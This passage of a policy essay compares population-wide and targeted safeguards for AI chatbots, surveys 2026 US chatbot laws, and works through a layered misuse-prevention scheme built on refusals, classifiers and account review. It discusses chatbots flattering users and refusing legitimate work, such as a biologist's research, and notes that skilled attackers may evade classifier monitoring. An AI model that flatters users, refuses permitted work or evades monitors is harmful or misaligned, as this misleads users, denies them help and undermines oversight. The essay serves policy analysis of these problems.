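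Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper very quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a good enough model, not the best. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

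Toner proposes treating the time between the first dangerous model and the wide availability of equivalent models as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what is coming and can prepare. Preparations might include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and helping power grid operators improve their security. Toner is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers these as a sketch. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

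These defences are a population strategy aimed at the possible victims. Unlike a ban or a model's refusal, a universal flu vaccine would protect people whoever the attacker was and whichever model they used, and it would also help against natural outbreaks. But vaccines and stockpiles need public money for prevention, which governments have often cut first.

Toner accepts that the plan could fail. The buffer might be too short if several new threats arrived within a few years, and the argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. Toner's argument is compatible with much of what Anderljung and Hazell recommend, including delays to open release. The main difference is that Toner sees a restriction as a way to gain time, so a refusal that lasts two years is worth much more if someone uses those years to prepare.

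### Do population measures favour the better-off?

Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin, two Canadian public health researchers, raised a different objection in 2008. They argued that population measures can improve average health while widening inequalities, because people with more money, education and time tend to respond first and gain most. They wanted governments to add programmes for vulnerable populations, meaning groups whose place in society exposes them to many risks at once. Rose's high-risk strategy would miss some of these people because it targets individuals with a bad reading on one particular risk.

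Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that the effect depends on the kind of measure. A campaign that urges people to eat less salt relies on each person to act, which is easiest for those with the most resources. A rule that takes salt out of bread changes the conditions everyone lives in, so it need not favour anyone.

Evidence from alcohol policy supports this reply, since Scotland's minimum unit price and Finland's tax cut both changed death rates most among worse-off people. High-risk programmes can also widen inequalities if poorer people are less likely to attend, as with the Danish health checks. A measure that changes conditions can still burden poor people more in other ways, such as higher prices.

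Retraining a hosted model is like taking salt out of bread, because users benefit without knowing about it. Optional safety settings and warnings rely on users to act, as a public health campaign does. But the comparison with bread holds only if developers improve the free version of a chatbot at least as early as the paid ones.

### The liberty objection

Bruce Charlton, a British doctor and academic, criticised Rose's population strategy in 1995 partly because of what it implies for individual freedom. The strategy gives governments a reason to manage the habits of healthy people, most of whom will gain almost nothing, and nobody can opt out of a change to the whole environment the way a patient can refuse a pill.

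This objection is weaker for AI models than for food or drink, because there is no natural version of a chatbot for the developer to leave alone. Making a model more flattering changes every copy just as much as making it less flattering. High-risk measures also restrict freedom, since a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users it wants to target.

A default that users can change answers more of the objection. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, recommends that chatbots start with limited flattery, no imitation of human feelings and no romantic or sexual conversation. Users could open an account to switch some of these features on. An adult who wants a romantic companion could still have one, and someone who might otherwise drift into the habit would at least have to decide to start.

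If users can turn off a safeguard, those who most want the risky feature will be the first to do so, and some of them will be the people it harms. Optional safeguards also cannot work against misuse, since an attacker would turn them off.

### Can many small benefits outweigh one large risk?

In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John describes an epidemiologist who, after giving a talk in praise of population strategies, complained that a friend had been fined for driving at just over 80 on the motorway when the police could have been chasing reckless young drivers. By the reasoning in the talk, the police might have been right to fine the friend.

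One explanation is that people find Rose's arithmetic hard to absorb. John suggests another, which is that people want both to do as much good as possible overall and to help those in the greatest danger, and these separate moral reasons sometimes conflict.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two safeguards. The first lowers the yearly risk of serious harm for 1,000 vulnerable users from 2% to 1%, sparing 10 people. The second lowers the risk for 100 million users by 1 in 5 million each, sparing 20. The second prevents more harm. But each vulnerable user would gain 50,000 times as much from the first as an ordinary user would from the second, and so seems to have a far stronger claim to protection.

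A defender of the second safeguard can reply that its benefits only look tiny. Twenty people will avoid a serious harm, and each gains as much as any of the 10, although nobody can say beforehand who the 20 are. This reply is strong, but it does not remove the feeling that 1,000 people in known danger have been passed over, especially if they were already worse off than everyone else.

John also questions whether a person's risk can be measured the way blood pressure can. The estimate changes with the group the person is placed in. A 16-year-old who writes about despair late at night might count as a low-risk user of a popular app, a member of a susceptible age group, or a person in crisis. Whether the teenager counts as being at greatest risk therefore depends partly on which description a company uses.

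Adding up small amounts leads to stranger results when the amounts are burdens. If 1.2 billion people each spent five seconds a week dismissing a reminder, they would together lose about 190 years every week, or more than two human lifetimes. Few people would conclude that the reminder must save more than two lives a week to be worthwhile, because nobody loses anything that matters. If so, a mild safeguard for everyone is easier to justify than the total suggests. The same reasoning makes a wrongful ban harder to justify, because a small gain in safety for everyone else would not be enough to justify a large loss to one innocent person. A default can also place a large burden on one person, as when a model refuses a biologist's legitimate work.

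### Design limits for everyone, or tools for parents

The dispute over chatbot regulation raises many of the same questions. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) sets out the position of Data & Society, a research institute that wants design limits for users of all ages. Its researchers interviewed chatbot users, clinicians and developers for more than a year, and found that people turned to general-purpose chatbots when alone and upset, knowing they were not talking to a human. Many state laws rely on notices telling users that a chatbot is not human, which these users already knew. The interview findings fit the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce the effect of flattery.

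Oduro wants states to ban chatbots from pretending to be physically present or encouraging users to withdraw from other people. Companies would have to make conversations less intense after a certain time and treat reinforcing delusions as a safety failure. They would also have to report how often their crisis detection is triggered, how often it is wrong and how long users wait for human help. Those figures would let outsiders judge whether screening works. The research behind these proposals comes from interviews, so it does not show how many users are harmed.

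The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues for targeted measures in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on once for a device to tell apps and websites that the user is under age. Parents would also get better controls over time, privacy and content, and chatbots would have to refer suicidal children to help. ITIF opposes banning minors from chatbots, setting legal time limits and requiring age checks for everyone.

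Its best argument concerns age checks. A company has to check adults to find the children, so a measure meant for children takes some privacy from everyone. Adults without identity documents might also lose access. The child flag avoids these problems, but like parental controls, it works only if a parent knows about it and uses it. Children whose parents are absent or overwhelmed may need protection most, so the inequality objection applies to this targeted measure too.

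ITIF's argument against limits on sycophancy is weaker. It cites the study by Cheng and colleagues to show that users like affirming chatbots, but the same study found that flattery made people less willing to repair a quarrel. ITIF also reports that only 9% of Claude's answers are sycophantic, but Anthropic's figure covered only requests for personal guidance, and the rate was much higher for questions about relationships. ITIF is right, though, that a legal ban needs a definition, and people disagree about what is flattery and what is good manners.

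The two sides disagree mainly about whether adults need protection as well. JCOTS found documented harm among both adults and minors, and concluded that the risks come from design features that most chatbots share. It admits there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway, because voluntary promises by social media companies achieved little while researchers spent years looking for conclusive evidence.

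The figures JCOTS collects also suggest that rules only for products sold as companions would miss much of the problem. In a test with simulated teenage emergencies, companion bots responded appropriately 22.2% of the time and general-purpose chatbots more than 80% of the time. But 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT, and only 9% use Character.AI, a popular companion service. At those rates, if each user had one emergency, Character.AI would give about seven bad responses for every 100 teenagers and ChatGPT up to 12. These estimates are rough, because the test averaged over 25 products and teenagers may confide more in companion bots.

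### What the laws do

American states have moved faster than Congress. JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Eichen and Leong (2026) list 11 states with such laws by June in *Chatbot laws*, including New York, Colorado and Washington. Most of the laws require notices and plans for dealing with suicidal users. Gluck and Fryc (2026) point out in *Common Chatbot Provisions* that the notices vary in scope, because some laws protect all users and others only minors.

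| Law or bill | Status | Main measures for chatbots | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Notice that a companion bot is not human, if users might think it is; crisis referrals; extra protection for known minors | Both |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed in September 2026; main duties start in July 2027 | Safer defaults for children, or for everyone if the company does not determine ages; crisis measures | Both |
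| New York's companion law | Passed in 2025 | Notice that the bot is not human; crisis referrals | Both |
| Illinois's therapy law | Passed in 2025 | Ban on chatbots designed to provide therapy | Population |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed by the House in June 2026 | Notices, crisis resources and break reminders, mainly for minors | Mostly high-risk, by group |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 | Ban on AI companions for minors, with age checks for all users of companions | High-risk, by group |

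SB 243, among the first of these laws, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). It requires a break reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). From July 2027 companies must also report how many crisis referrals they make each year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not require companies to make the chatbot itself less flattering or less absorbing, a gap Oduro criticizes.

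Adam's Law fills much of that gap for children. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, it passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a bill that ITIF describes as a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

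GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets companies either determine each user's age, relying largely on a signal from the user's device, or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. These include a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, no push notifications, and no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can loosen the limits for a child, so the law also protects children whose parents do nothing. Companies must also take reasonable steps to prevent excessive flattery of children, assess the risks before releasing a new bot, and pay for independent audits.

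When a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line or notify a linked parent, unless notifying the parent would endanger the child. The text lets companies choose between the two, which matters for a child whose parents are part of the danger, although news reports have described the rule as a duty to alert parents.

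California also signed a law that requires social media companies to either drop "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or exclude those users. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the law amounts to a ban that would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The same objection would apply to a chatbot company that found it cheaper to exclude children than to redesign its product.

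Congress has not settled on an approach. The House passed its package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the package lacks a "duty of care", a general obligation to prevent harm to children, which senators regard as essential. ITIF warns that such a vague duty would push companies to block helpful information about suicide or eating disorders. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) names the rival Senate measure as the main obstacle. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, and some senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

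### A worked combination

A company can also combine the strategies in layers, applying stronger measures to fewer people. The following example uses invented numbers. In one week, 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users want help to seriously hurt someone.

By default, the model refuses the dangerous part of a request, whoever sends it, and otherwise helps as usual. Suppose this prevents 40% of the harm. The model will occasionally refuse ordinary users by mistake.

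A fast classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads every conversation. It flags 9,000 of the dangerous users and about a million others. The only immediate consequence is that a slower, more powerful classifier reads the whole conversation. This second classifier confirms 80% of the 9,000 dangerous users, or 7,200. It also repeats the first classifier's mistake for a tenth of the others and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which leaves about 109,000 innocent people flagged. Everyone still flagged gets more cautious answers for the rest of that conversation. Suppose this halves the harm that the 7,200 would have done.

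**Account action.** The second classifier sends a case to staff only if the user has named a victim or described a specific plan. Staff receive the cases of 1,500 of the dangerous users and 5,000 others, and at half an hour per case the company needs about 80 reviewers. They confirm 1,200 of the dangerous users and wrongly confirm 50 others. The company closes these 1,250 accounts and tells the police about imminent threats. Suppose the 1,500 dangerous users would have caused half of the remaining harm, and account action prevents half of the harm the confirmed users would have caused.

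| Layer | People affected | Share of them who are dangerous | Harm prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default refusal | 100 million | 0.01% | 40 |
| More cautious answers | about 116,000 | 6% | 22 |
| Account action | 1,250 | 96% | 8 |

Together the layers prevent about 70% of the harm. If the company had instead closed every account that the first classifier flagged, it would have closed about a million a week, more than 99% of them by mistake.

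The default prevents the most harm and needs no judgement about anyone. The second check catches many of the people who get around the default, and because its consequences are mild, the company can accept that 94% of those affected are innocent. Account action prevents the least additional harm, partly because the first two layers have already prevented so much. But it is the only layer that can bring in someone able to deal with the person, and the company can learn from confirmed cases what to look for. It also wrongly closes about 2,600 accounts a year, so the company needs a quick and fair appeal process.

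The total assumes that the layers fail independently. But someone skilled enough to get past the default is probably also better at avoiding a classifier. If the second and third layers were only half as effective against such people, the total would fall from about 70% to about 56%. The company would learn this only by testing all the layers together against people trying to beat them.

The same structure suits users in a suicidal crisis, though the actions differ. The model responds well to anyone in distress, asks a direct question when a classifier detects possible risk, and connects the person to a counsellor or alerts a parent only when the danger seems immediate. Adam's Law follows roughly this order for children.

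A mild default is wrong for misuse that could kill thousands. If only one user in 100 million is planning such an attack, the second check may miss that person, and closing the account afterwards would not undo the harm. The default would have to be strict for everyone, with verified access for scientists who need more. Even this would protect people only until a comparable model was available to download. After that, people would have to rely on the defences that Toner wants governments to build in the meantime.
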